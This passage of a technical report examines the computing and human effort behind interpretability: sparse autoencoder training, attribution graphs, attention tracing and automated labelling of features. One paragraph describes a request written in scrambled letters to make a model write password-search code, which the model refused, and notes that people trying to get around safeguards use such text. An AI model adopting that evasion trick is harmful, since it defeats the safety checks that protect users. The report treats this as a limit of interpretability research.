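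The method looks weaker for covering whole models. In further tests on GPT-2 and one layer of Gemma 2 2B, it worked well on the residual stream but less well on attention and MLP outputs. Transcoders, the dictionaries researchers use for tracing, have to reproduce MLP outputs, so the tenfold saving may not apply to them.

### When more data stops helping

Fewer activations need to be stored if an SAE can learn from the same ones several times. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, tested how much activations can be reused. They kept the total amount of training fixed and varied how much of the data was fresh, from using each activation once to going through a small stored sample 128 times.

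Their main experiments used the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, with dictionaries of 16,000 to 128,000 latents, an average of 32 active latents and up to 1.28 billion tokens of training. The variance explained rose quickly as the stored sample grew and then levelled off. They counted a sample as large enough when the variance explained was within half a percentage point of the best result.

| Latents | Variance explained at best | Different activations needed | Reduction in storage |
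|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 65% | 20 million | 64-fold |
| 32,000 | 68% | 40 million | 32-fold |
| 64,000 | 70% | 80 million | 16-fold |
| 128,000 | 72% | 160 million | 8-fold |

(These figures are for the largest training budget.)

The sample had to double whenever the dictionary doubled in size. At every size, each latent needed to be active on an average of about 39,000 different activations (calculated from the table), although each sample size the team tested was double the last. The storage saving therefore shrinks as dictionaries grow, unless training also gets longer. For the largest dictionary, the sample still took up 1.2 tebibytes for a single layer, down from 9.5.

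Small dictionaries also stopped benefiting from more total training before large ones did. When training doubled from 640 million to 1.28 billion tokens, the variance explained rose by less than 0.1 percentage points for the smallest dictionary and by almost 1 point for the largest.

Reusing activations saves much less computing than storage. The target model has to produce fewer activations, but the SAE still processes every repeat. Running Llama 3.1 8B up to its middle layer takes about 7 billion FLOP per token, and training an SAE with 128,000 latents takes about 6.4 billion more. An eightfold reduction in the first part lowers the total by about 45%. With 1 million latents, the SAE's part grows to about 52 billion, and the same reduction saves only about 10%. (These are calculations that ignore sparse kernels; Koriagin and colleagues did not measure running time.)

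A small sample is also risky for anyone looking for rare concepts. If a concept occurs with probability *p* on each token, the chance that a sample of *U* tokens misses it completely is about

(1 − p)^U

A sample of 160 million tokens has an 85% chance of missing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, compared with 28% for 1.28 billion fresh tokens. Repeating the smaller sample cannot recover a missed concept, and the omission would barely change the average error.

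In the other quality checks, scores for how well a language model could describe the latents stayed high, but feature absorption got somewhat worse with more varied data in two of the three dictionary sizes tested. The levelling off also appeared in other layers, in three of Alibaba's Qwen models, and on mathematical text and Python code. All the main results come from single training runs, and nobody has tested whether the pattern holds for dictionaries of many millions of latents.

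### Reusing a dictionary for the chat version

Developers usually train a base model on general text and then adjust it to follow instructions and hold conversations. People use the chat version, and its internal activity is similar enough to the base model's that a team can start from the dictionary already built for the base model.

McDougall and colleagues built every chat-model dictionary in Google's second collection by continuing to train the base model's dictionaries. They took user prompts from public datasets, had the Gemma 3 chat models answer them, and trained on the resulting activations. They cite earlier work at Google DeepMind which found that most latents carry over without being replaced. Starting from the base model's dictionaries made training converge faster and kept the latents in matching positions, so researchers can compare the base and chat versions latent by latent.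 McDougall and colleagues don't say how many training tokens this saved.

The alternative is to train dictionaries from scratch. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for three chat models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. They used 14 Nvidia H20 chips and 5 to 9 billion tokens per model, and each dictionary had 16,000 or 65,000 latents. The largest model has 8 billion parameters, and they have so far covered only the first nine of its 36 layers. Covering even a fairly small model is still difficult for a group with a few dozen chips or fewer.

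### How large the published dictionaries are

Teams have recently put more effort into covering every layer of a model than into making any one dictionary larger. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, covers every layer of seven models, which works out to 544 SAEs, all on the residual stream. The largest of these models is a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active on each token.

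| Project | Target model | Latents in the largest dictionary | Layers covered at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 16 million | one |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | one |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 1 million | three of 42 |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million in total | all, in one CLT |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | 1 million | four |
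| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3.5-27B | 80,000 | all 64 |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 128,000 | all 40 |

The first two projects in the table date from 2024, and none of the later ones has as many latents at a single layer as Anthropic's dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. Haiku's CLT has fewer even in all its layers combined, and the whole-model collections are far smaller at each layer. If the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet carried over, an 80,000-latent dictionary would probably lack latents for concepts mentioned less than once in 80,000 tokens. Such a dictionary can still be useful. The Qwen team, for instance, found a latent for Chinese text and suppressed it to stop a model from slipping into Chinese in an English answer.

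The figures for commercial models are the hardest to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues give the number of latents and training tokens for Haiku's CLT, but they estimate the computing only for CLTs on Google's open models. Outsiders would need Haiku's width and number of layers to calculate how much computing its CLT took, and the computing used to train Haiku to express that as a share. Open weights reveal a model's width and number of layers, but the Qwen team's description of its training gives neither the number of tokens nor the computing used. Anyone budgeting for a new model would also have to allow for the trial runs needed to choose the settings, because an estimate for a single successful run leaves them out.

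## How much computing and human time does it take to explain one answer?

Explaining one answer to a short prompt takes little computing but a lot of human time. By the estimate below, a single chip can trace one predicted token on a 50-token prompt in seconds. A person then needs a few hours to understand the result, and Anthropic's researchers gained satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Long prompts also take a lot of computing.

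### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how the active latents led to one predicted token on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) in six steps.

1. Run the target model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. Replace the output of every MLP with the CLT's reconstruction.
3. Add the reconstruction error back at each layer and token as a fixed quantity, called an error node.
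4. Freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each token takes from each earlier one, and the factors by which the model rescales its vectors.
5. Run a backward pass from the predicted token, and another from each active latent, to find what contributed to it.
6. Remove the nodes and links that matter least.

Adding the errors back makes the altered model's output on this prompt identical to the original's. Freezing makes every direct link between two latents linear, so the strength of a link is a simple product:

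link = a × w

Here *a* is the strength of the source latent and *w* is how much each unit of that strength adds to the target latent's input. A latent's input is the sum of all the links into it. In an invented example, a latent that promotes the answer "DAG" receives 0.6 from a latent for "Digital", 0.5 from one for "Analytics", 0.4 from one for "Group" and −0.2 from error nodes, for a total of 1.3.

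A backward pass, which is also used in training, computes how earlier quantities affect a later one. In tracing, it starts at one latent's input and runs back through the frozen attention and the residual stream, giving that latent's sensitivity to every earlier layer and token. The program multiplies this sensitivity by what each earlier latent wrote there, so one pass is enough to find all the links into one latent.

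### The acronym example

In one example, Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer research model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The model continued with "DAG", which is a single token in its vocabulary.

The graph has three main paths to "DAG", starting from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". The latents for each word activate others that promote its first letter in the right position, and these activate latents that promote "DAG" as a whole. Other latents detect that the text is inside an acronym that already begins with N.

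This description is a summary that people made by hand. Three latents respond to the word "digital" in various contexts, but only the letter D matters on this prompt. The team put them in one group, called a supernode, and drew the diagram with supernodes instead of single latents.

To test the diagram, the team reversed the sign of all the latents in one supernode and measured the effect on the other supernodes. Suppressing the latents for a word weakened the latents for its first letter. The supernode for "DA" weakened when the team suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics", as the diagram predicts. The supernode for "A" as the second letter contains only one latent, and reversing it barely changed the output until the team made the intervention five times as strong.

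The explanation leaves out the word "National", which has almost no influence in the graph. The team suspects that the word acts by changing where the model's attention goes, which the method holds fixed.

### How the computing grows with the prompt

Ameisen and colleagues report that the computing needed for a graph is proportional to the number of active latents, and that backward passes account for most of it. Their largest CLT for the research model had an average of 88 active latents per token, and their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 235. At 100 active latents per token, a 50-token prompt needs about 5,000 backward passes and a 10,000-token prompt needs about 1 million. Each pass also covers more text when the prompt is longer, so the total computing grows roughly with the square of the prompt's length.

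Gemma 2 9B can serve as an example. Of the six operations per parameter and token in the rule of thumb for training, two carry the signal backwards, and tracing needs only those:

FLOP ≈ 2 × 9.2 billion × tokens × active latents

| Prompt | Active latents | Possible links | FLOP | Time on one H100 chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 5,000 | 12.5 million | 4.6 × 10^15 | 9 seconds |
| 1,000 tokens | 100,000 | 5 billion | 1.8 × 10^18 | 1 hour |
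| 10,000 tokens | 1 million | 500 billion | 1.8 × 10^20 | 100 hours |

(Everything in the table is a calculation. The times assume that the chip runs at half its theoretical speed, as in the CLT training estimates.)

The operation counts are somewhat high because a pass can skip the MLPs and stop at the first layer. The times may still be too low, since many short passes use a chip inefficiently. Ameisen and colleagues evaluated their graphs on only 260 prompts because generating them took a lot of computing.

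By these figures, training the CLT for Gemma 2 9B takes as much computing as tracing 1.5 million short prompts, or about 40 prompts of 10,000 tokens. At that length, storage is also a problem, since 500 billion links at two bytes each take up a terabyte.

For longer prompts, the team can build the graph adaptively. The program starts from the predicted token, estimates which latents influence it most, runs backward passes from those, then updates its estimates. It stops after a set number of latents and counts the unexplored ones as errors. By the same formula, exploring 5,000 latents on the 10,000-token prompt cuts the time from about 100 hours to half an hour. The time also grows only in proportion to the prompt's length. However, the search may miss an influence that looked unimportant at first.

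Another approach is to build graphs from units larger than tokens. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) uses whole turns of a conversation. If each unit had 100 active latents, the graph for a hypothetical 10,000-token conversation with 20 turns would start with 2,000 latents instead of a million. In one test, the researchers looked for the paragraph of a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that mattered for a given question. The relevant paragraph's share of the influence was always higher than it was for a neutral question, but for a request to write a sonnet the difference was only about half a percentage point, which is a weak signal to base an explanation on.

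All these costs are for one predicted token. An answer of 300 tokens contains 300 predictions, each with its own graph. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how language models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, merged the graphs for separate tokens into one graph per response. The merged graphs show which concepts recur, but the study does not treat them as evidence of what caused the response.

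### Pruning the graph

A graph with 5,000 latents is far too large to read. Birardi and Paulo, in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, likewise say that CLT circuits have thousands of nodes even for short prompts. The program therefore ranks the nodes by their influence on the predicted token, including indirect influence through other nodes.

It first makes all links positive and rescales them so that the links into each node add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its links. Suppose a "say DAG" latent provides 0.5 of the output's input, and a "Digital" latent provides 0.2 of the input to "say DAG" and another 0.05 of the output's input directly. The influence of "Digital" is then

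0.5 × 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.15

For a whole graph, the program adds up the paths of every length with one matrix calculation:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

*A* holds the rescaled links, *I* is the identity matrix and *B* holds the total influences. The program keeps the most influential nodes until they account for about 80% of the total, and then the links that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the links. For the 50-token prompt in the table, it would cut 5,000 latents to about 500 and 12.5 million links to about 25,000, which agrees with the "hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges" that Ameisen and colleagues describe.

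They chose the 80% by hand as a compromise between keeping important paths and keeping the graph readable. They also published the results of other choices for a similar acronym prompt.

| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score is the share of the important nodes' input that the graph accounts for, with removed nodes counted as errors. If a person spent two minutes on each node (an invented figure), the default graph would take just under two hours to read and the largest one almost eight. In return for the extra six hours, the reader would get a graph that scores 0.87 instead of 0.70.

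### The hours of reading

The best-known figure for human time comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which announced the circuit-tracing work and reports that understanding the circuits takes "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of only tens of words. At an assumed $50 an hour for the person and $3 an hour for the chip, three hours of reading costs $150, and the computing in the table costs less than a cent.

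Much of the time goes into labelling and grouping. Latents that respond to one word, or promote one word, are fairly easy to label. Those in the middle layers are more abstract, and a researcher may have to look at the texts that activate them, the words they promote and the latents they connect to. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable. They also tried to group latents automatically, and no method produced all the groupings they needed. (Later work uses language models for both tasks.)

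Even careful labels can be wrong. When the team studied how Haiku adds two-digit numbers, it checked every latent against all 10,000 possible sums and found many mistakes in the labels it had based on ordinary text. One latent that seemed to represent sums ending in 5 actually detected that one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. Few subjects allow such a complete check, so similar mistakes would usually go unnoticed.

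Failed attempts add to the time needed per explanation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Haiku and estimated that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, each satisfying explanation takes four times as long as a single attempt, or about 12 hours at three hours per attempt. They do not report how long failed attempts took, and a researcher may quickly give up on a graph that looks unpromising.

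"Satisfying" is also the team's own judgement, and they say that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The results in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) were no more encouraging. A language model picked the 10 most promising of 1,000 graphs for Gemma 2 2B, and the researchers found two of the 10 interesting.

### Does the effort grow with the model, the prompt or the behaviour?

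Nobody seems to have measured how reading time changes when only the size of the model varies. The evidence is a handful of case studies, some of which suggest that reading time rises with model size and others that it falls.

Some behaviours involve similar internal steps in models of different sizes. When Haiku is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, latents for Texas activate, followed by latents for Austin. *ADAG* (2026) notes that researchers who read the circuits by hand found very similar steps in Haiku, in another closed model and in the open Llama 3.1 8B. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues found the same families of latents in the 18-layer model and in Haiku. They presented Haiku's because the patterns were clearer in that model, even though it is the more capable of the two.

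Larger dictionaries, however, create more work. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them, but found none. Latents seemed to become more specific as the CLT grew, so people have to find and group more of them to recover one simple idea. If a larger target model needs a larger CLT, explaining its answers will probably take longer for this reason alone.

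An older study of a much larger model, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), separates two kinds of effort. It examined how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, gets from knowing the right answer to a multiple-choice question to choosing the right letter. The study used no learned dictionary. It needed a large model because the 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter only 26% of the time, about as often as guessing would, compared with 68% for Chinchilla.

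Finding the relevant parts of Chinchilla was manageable. The model has 80 layers, each with one MLP and 64 attention heads (units that move information between tokens), for a total of 5,200 components. Their contributions to the final scores add up, so the team could calculate all of them from one run per prompt. Of these components, 45 (32 heads and 13 MLPs) provided 80% of the total positive contribution. When the team copied the activity of these 45 from one question into another, the model mostly gave the answer to the first question.

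Understanding what those parts represent was harder. The most interesting heads attend to the letter of the correct answer and copy it to the output. The team could compress the information that steers these heads into three dimensions without loss, and guessed that it meant "the Nth item in a list". When they tested this by replacing A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the performance. The explanation was therefore partly right, and it covered only the last stage of one circuit, on six topics that the model was good at. The tools for locating components worked at 70 billion parameters, but interpreting those components remained slow and incomplete.

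Prompt length probably matters more than model size, though here too the evidence is limited. Anthropic says that analyzing the thousands of words in modern models' written reasoning will require better methods and perhaps AI help in reading the results. If hours grew in proportion to length, three hours for 30 words would become 300 hours for 3,000. This is only an illustration, because large parts of a long prompt may not influence the answer.

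The effort needed depends most clearly on the behaviour being explained. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku often chooses a rhyming word before it starts the line, but they saw latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They couldn't tell whether Haiku hadn't planned the other poems or the CLT lacked latents for the planned words. Graphs also explain little when a latent matters because it is inactive. For instance, Haiku declines to answer questions by default, and latents for well-known people suppress that response. To see this, the researchers had to analyse and compare two prompts instead of one, about Michael Jordan and an invented "Michael Batkin".

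### When errors hide the cause

Error nodes influence other nodes, but nothing in the graph explains where they come from. On a prompt that the research model completes with "telephone", the completeness score before pruning was 0.80, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the words of the prompt, and the rest started at error nodes.

The gap arises because errors build up along a path. If 80% of the input is explained at every step, a two-step path is 64% explained and a four-step path only 41%. The main benefit of a CLT is that it shortens paths. On a different prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with an ordinary transcoder at each layer.

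Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku to write a program that searches for passwords, spelling the request in a scrambled mix of letters and capitals. Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could see latents for refusal but could not trace what had activated them. The CLT had seen little text like this in training. People who try to get around a model's safeguards often use strange text on purpose, so this kind of failure is likely to be common in the cases that safety teams most need to explain.

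### Explaining attention

Freezing attention causes another kind of gap. Haiku correctly answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The original graph traces this answer to the "B" in front of the right option, but doesn't show how the model identified the right option. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this limitation made their graphs essentially useless.

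Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part. A head decides how much one token should attend to another by computing a score from the two tokens' residual streams. If SAEs break both streams into latents, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢᵀ W uⱼ)

The *a*'s are the strengths of the latents on the attending token, and the *b*'s are the strengths of the latents on the token it attends to. *v* and *u* are the latents' directions, and *W* holds the head's weights. (The full sum also includes bias and error terms.) The pairs that contribute most to the sum explain why the head attended to that token.

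On the multiple-choice question, the important heads responded to latents for "correct answer" on the text of option B. The team tested this explanation by suppressing these latents on B and adding them to A or C, and reported that the results supported it. In another example, Haiku completes "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", a name from the previous sentence. The heads involved respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the team blocked these heads from reading the "name of an aunt or uncle" latents, Haiku gave common names for aunts instead.

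These explanations require more computing and reading. With 100 active latents on each token, one head's score for one pair of tokens has 10,000 terms (100 × 100). The team also had to find out which heads carried each link. The number of possible routes through successive heads grows exponentially with the distance between layers, so they trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drew links only between neighbouring layers. This keeps the routes simple but loses the CLT's short paths. The links through the MLPs are also no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt being studied. A high score doesn't fully explain why a head attends to a token, because attention also depends on the other tokens' scores. People still have to search by hand for whatever kept the head from attending to those tokens instead.

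### A readable graph can be wrong

An attribution graph describes the CLT's computation, which may differ from the target model's even when the outputs agree. Without the error terms, which force an exact match, the outputs agreed on only half of the research model's test prompts.

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the two versions compute in the same way by disturbing the activations in both and comparing the effects. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew over further layers. Larger CLTs reconstruct the activations better, but they were slightly less faithful in the direction of the changes and noticeably less faithful in the size of the changes. A team therefore can't assume that a larger dictionary will also make its graphs more faithful.

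Experiments on individual latents gave a more favorable result. Across 20 prompts, the team switched off each latent in turn and measured the effects on later ones, which had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs assigned. This supports the general picture reasonably well, but the team froze attention during the measurements. With attention frozen, an intervention confirms a direct link almost automatically, so tests of indirect effects further along are more informative.

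*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, an ICML 2026 paper, describes CLTs trained on a small logical network whose computation the researchers already knew. The CLTs could replace a circuit of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. They still produced the right outputs, but the explanation left out the intermediate steps.

The sparsity penalty encourages this. In Anthropic's version, the penalty on a latent depends on the combined length of the vectors it writes to all layers. A latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of ten layers has a combined length of √10, or about 3.2. Ten latents that each write a vector of length 1 to a single layer have a total length of 10. By this calculation, using one early latent for all the stages incurs at most about a third of the penalty of representing each stage separately.

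The property that shortens the reading can therefore also mislead. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a mild case of this. With one transcoder per layer, a prompt about Copenhagen produced a chain in which latents for Copenhagen and Denmark kept reinforcing each other. The CLT reduced this chain to a few latents in the first layer, which is much easier to read but hides the reinforcement.

It is unclear how often this happens in real language models. The ICML paper reports that CLTs and per-layer transcoders sometimes suggested very different explanations of the same behaviour, but it calls this evidence preliminary. CLTs do not always skip steps. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues found both a path through Texas and a direct one from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas latents with latents for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento", so the model was using the intermediate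 step. The cost of any explanation that someone intends to rely on should include checks like this.

### Tracing neurons without a dictionary

Researchers who can't train a CLT depend on what others have released. *Risk and Refusal* couldn't trace the models it set out to evaluate because they lacked open weights or compatible transcoders. It instead traced three open models with fewer than 3 billion parameters each. For one of them, it had to use a related model and that model's transcoders as a stand-in.

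Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, avoid the problem by tracing the target model's own neurons, which requires no dictionary training and introduces no reconstruction errors. Neurons had looked unpromising in earlier comparisons because those comparisons used the MLP's output, whose coordinates have no special meaning. Using the neurons' values before the MLP mixes them together gave circuits about 100 times smaller than using the output.

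The team tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with a grammar task, in which the model has to choose "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". The measure, *m*, is how strongly the model prefers the right verb. They kept a small set of neurons as they were, set all the others to their average values and calculated

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

where *m_none* is the preference when every neuron is at its average. A second score, called completeness, puts the preference that remains after removing only the circuit in place of *m_circuit*. It is unrelated to Anthropic's score of that name, and here lower is better. If the full model's preference is 4, the circuit alone gives 3.8 and removing the circuit leaves 0.2, with *m_none* at zero, then faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness 0.05 (invented values). About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on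 both, which is as few as with SAE latents.

The program also needs little computing. It scores every neuron's effect on the output with one backward pass per example, while the usual method took ten and gave worse results. Drawing the links between neurons takes more passes, but only from the few hundred neurons that remain.

People may still need to spend as many hours reading, however, because a small circuit is useful only if they can tell what its parts do, and neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues compared the most strongly active neurons with two kinds of transcoder and found both kinds substantially better, including on how well language models could interpret the units. Arora and colleagues did find small groups of neurons with clear roles in questions like the Dallas one, such as linking a city to its state, and could change the model's answer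 by altering them. But the grammar circuits came from 300 pairs of similar sentences, so they explain a task rather than a single answer to an unusual prompt. The method also freezes attention, so it can't show why an attention head attended to some tokens rather than others.

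## Can stronger language models write and check the feature labels?

Language models already label neurons and latents about as well as people do on the usual automatic scores, for a small fraction of the price. Checking that a label is precise costs much more than writing it. It is still unclear whether the labelling models improve as fast as target models become harder to explain.

At one minute each, people would need about 280 working years to label the 34 million latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary, or 100 years for the 12 million live ones. One minute is also optimistic. When Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, timed an expert on 100 neurons, the work took 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that speed the live latents alone would take 360 years. (The totals are calculations that assume 2,000 working hours a year.)

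### Labelling and scoring one neuron

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write and check labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. Researchers have since used the same procedure for latents. Suppose a neuron is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't".

1. **Explain.** The program runs 60,000 short excerpts through the target model and picks the five on which the neuron is most active. GPT-4, as the explainer model, sees these excerpts with the activation on each token and writes a short label, such as "the word 'stop'".
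2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 then sees only the label and some further excerpts, and predicts how active the neuron is on each token, from 0 to 10.
3. **Score.** The program computes the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

Suppose an excerpt reads "please don't stop" and the real activations on the three words are 0, 0 and 9. A simulator using the label predicts 0, 0 and 8, so the score is 1, even though the label leaves out "don't".

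Most of GPT-4's labels scored badly. The average was about 0.15, and just over 1,000 neurons, or 0.3%, reached 0.8. OpenAI's announcement of the same title reported that more capable explainer models scored higher, but that even GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did. Scores were also low for larger target models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain. In a separate test, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* examined the labels that ranked highest in confidence by GPT-4's scores and found high error rates even among those.

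A stronger simulator also raises the score, even when the labels stay the same. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) scored one set of labels with three simulators. The median score was 0.26 with Meta's Llama 8B, 0.29 with Llama 70B and 0.33 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two labelling methods are therefore comparable only if the same model scores both.

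### Cheaper ways to score a label

Simulation is expensive because the model has to predict a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues use an easier test, in which a reader who has only the label tries to tell text that activates the latent from text that doesn't. They tried four versions of this test and based their price estimates on up to 100 passages per latent.

| Method | What the scoring model does | Cost per 100,000 latents | Agreement with simulation | Agreement with people |
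|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the marked words in a passage fit the label | $676 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | Judges whether a whole passage fits the label | $588 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | Measures how similar the passage and the label are | $50 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | Measures how much the label helps to predict the passage | not given | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Simulation | Predicts the activation on every token | $3,600 | – | 0.60 |

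(Agreement is a rank correlation. The prices assume Llama 70B as the scorer, except for embedding, which uses a much smaller model.)

Fuzzing agreed with human ratings better than simulation did and cost less than a fifth as much, though people rated only 81 labels on about 700 passages. Simulation costs far more, about $18,700, when the model's provider hides its token probabilities, because the model then has to write out each prediction.

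Differences between a label's test scores can show what the label misses. Llama 70B labelled one latent "verbs that link a subject to additional information", and this label scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. It identifies the right words, such as "is", but not the contexts in which they activate the latent. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one test.

### Training a small explainer

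Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, lowered the cost by training small models to write and check the labels. They asked GPT-4o mini for 50 labels per neuron, kept the one with the highest simulation score, and trained GPT-4o mini to produce labels like the ones they kept. They trained Llama 3.1 8B as the simulator, to predict activations directly from a label and a text.

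They then labelled all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, keeping the best of 25 attempts each time. This cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. Each neuron has two labels, one for strongly positive and one for strongly negative activations, so each label cost about 2.3 cents. At $50 an hour, the expert's 3.6 minutes would cost $3.

The automatic labels also scored higher than the expert's, at 0.61 compared with 0.55. The comparison somewhat favours the automatic labels, because the expert could also revise labels against the simulator but tried an average of three per neuron, not 25. The simulator had also been trained on labels from a similar explainer. When Llama 70B without this training was the simulator, the scores fell to 0.38 for the automatic labels and 0.34 for the expert's. Changing the simulator therefore changed the scores more than three times as much as switching between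 automatic and expert labels.

The average score of the best label rose with the number of attempts, following a power law that levelled off towards a ceiling. Training the explainer raised that ceiling, and the untrained explainer would have needed about 150 attempts to match what the trained one achieved with 50. An 8-billion-parameter explainer, trained on labels written by the trained GPT-4o mini, did slightly better than that model. For this task, training seems to make up for a good deal of general ability.

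### How much a stronger explainer adds

Paulo and colleagues also compared explainers of different strength directly. The table gives the median scores. On fuzzing and detection, guessing scores about 0.5.

| Author of the label | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random label | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |
| Llama 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
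| Person | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |

Increasing the labelling model from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised scores by 0.03 to 0.06, depending on the test, and switching from Llama 70B to Claude added almost nothing. Labels written by people scored no higher on the two tests that need less computing but clearly higher on simulation, though people labelled only 100 latents.

This test doesn't show that explainers stopped improving in 2024. Paulo and colleagues had tuned their instructions for Llama, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far behind current models. The test may also have hidden some progress because all the explainers worked from the same kind of evidence, a few dozen passages that activate the latent. Even a better explainer can't find a distinction that the passages don't contain.

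### Letting the explainer run experiments

An explainer can get past this restriction by writing its own test sentences and running them through the target model. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 proposes several labels for a latent, writes a text for each that should activate the latent if the label is correct, checks the actual activations, and then accepts, rejects or revises the labels. For comparison, GPT-5 also wrote labels in the ordinary way from the same starting examples.

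They used two measures, predictive accuracy and generative accuracy. Predictive accuracy is close to the simulation score. For generative accuracy, a language model writes new sentences from the label alone, and the score is the share of those sentences that activate the latent at more than half of its highest known strength. A label that is too broad scores low on generative accuracy because many of the sentences written from it leave the latent inactive.

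| Target model | Generative accuracy, ordinary labels | Generative accuracy, with experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 |

(These are averages over four layers, calculated from the published results.)

Across the three models, generative accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.59, while predictive accuracy rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. The ordinary labels therefore described known examples fairly well but often failed on new ones. For example, one latent in Qwen3 4B was labeled "English negative contractions using 'n't'". When GPT-5 tested "won't" and "don't", the latent stayed inactive, and the label was narrowed to the ending of "can't". The study covered only ten latents per layer, so the averages are rough.

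Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, test both sides of a label's boundary. Their system, DAFI, writes prompts that the label covers and similar prompts that it excludes. It then combines the share of the first group that activate the latent, Act, with the share of the second that do not, Bnd:

input score = 2 × Act × Bnd / (Act + Bnd)

This average is low if either share is low. For example, a hypothetical label "stop" might have an Act of 0.3, because the latent does not activate on "bus stop" or "stop sign", and a Bnd of 0.95, because it also does not activate on "halt" or "pause". The label would score 0.46. On 100 latents from Gemma 2 2B, DAFI's revisions raised the average from 82.1% to 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE.

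Using more computing than this brought little improvement. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent from Anthropic, reached 94.0% with no budget limit on a smaller set of 25 latents, but it used about 18 times as many tokens per latent as DAFI. Liu and colleagues improved DAFI with less computing by having it store lessons from its successful revisions. After it had worked through 120 latents, the share of unseen latents that passed every check had risen from 58% to 92%, with most of the gain coming from the first 20.

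In both systems, the model that writes the label also helps devise the tests. If the model doesn't generate the relevant exception, that exception will be missing from both the label and the tests.

### Are explainers keeping pace with their targets?

OpenAI argued that automatic labelling would improve along with AI, since more capable models should write better explanations. But more capable models may also be harder to explain. Finding out which effect is larger would require testing a range of explainers on target models of different sizes, with comparable dictionaries and the same scorer, which none of these studies did.

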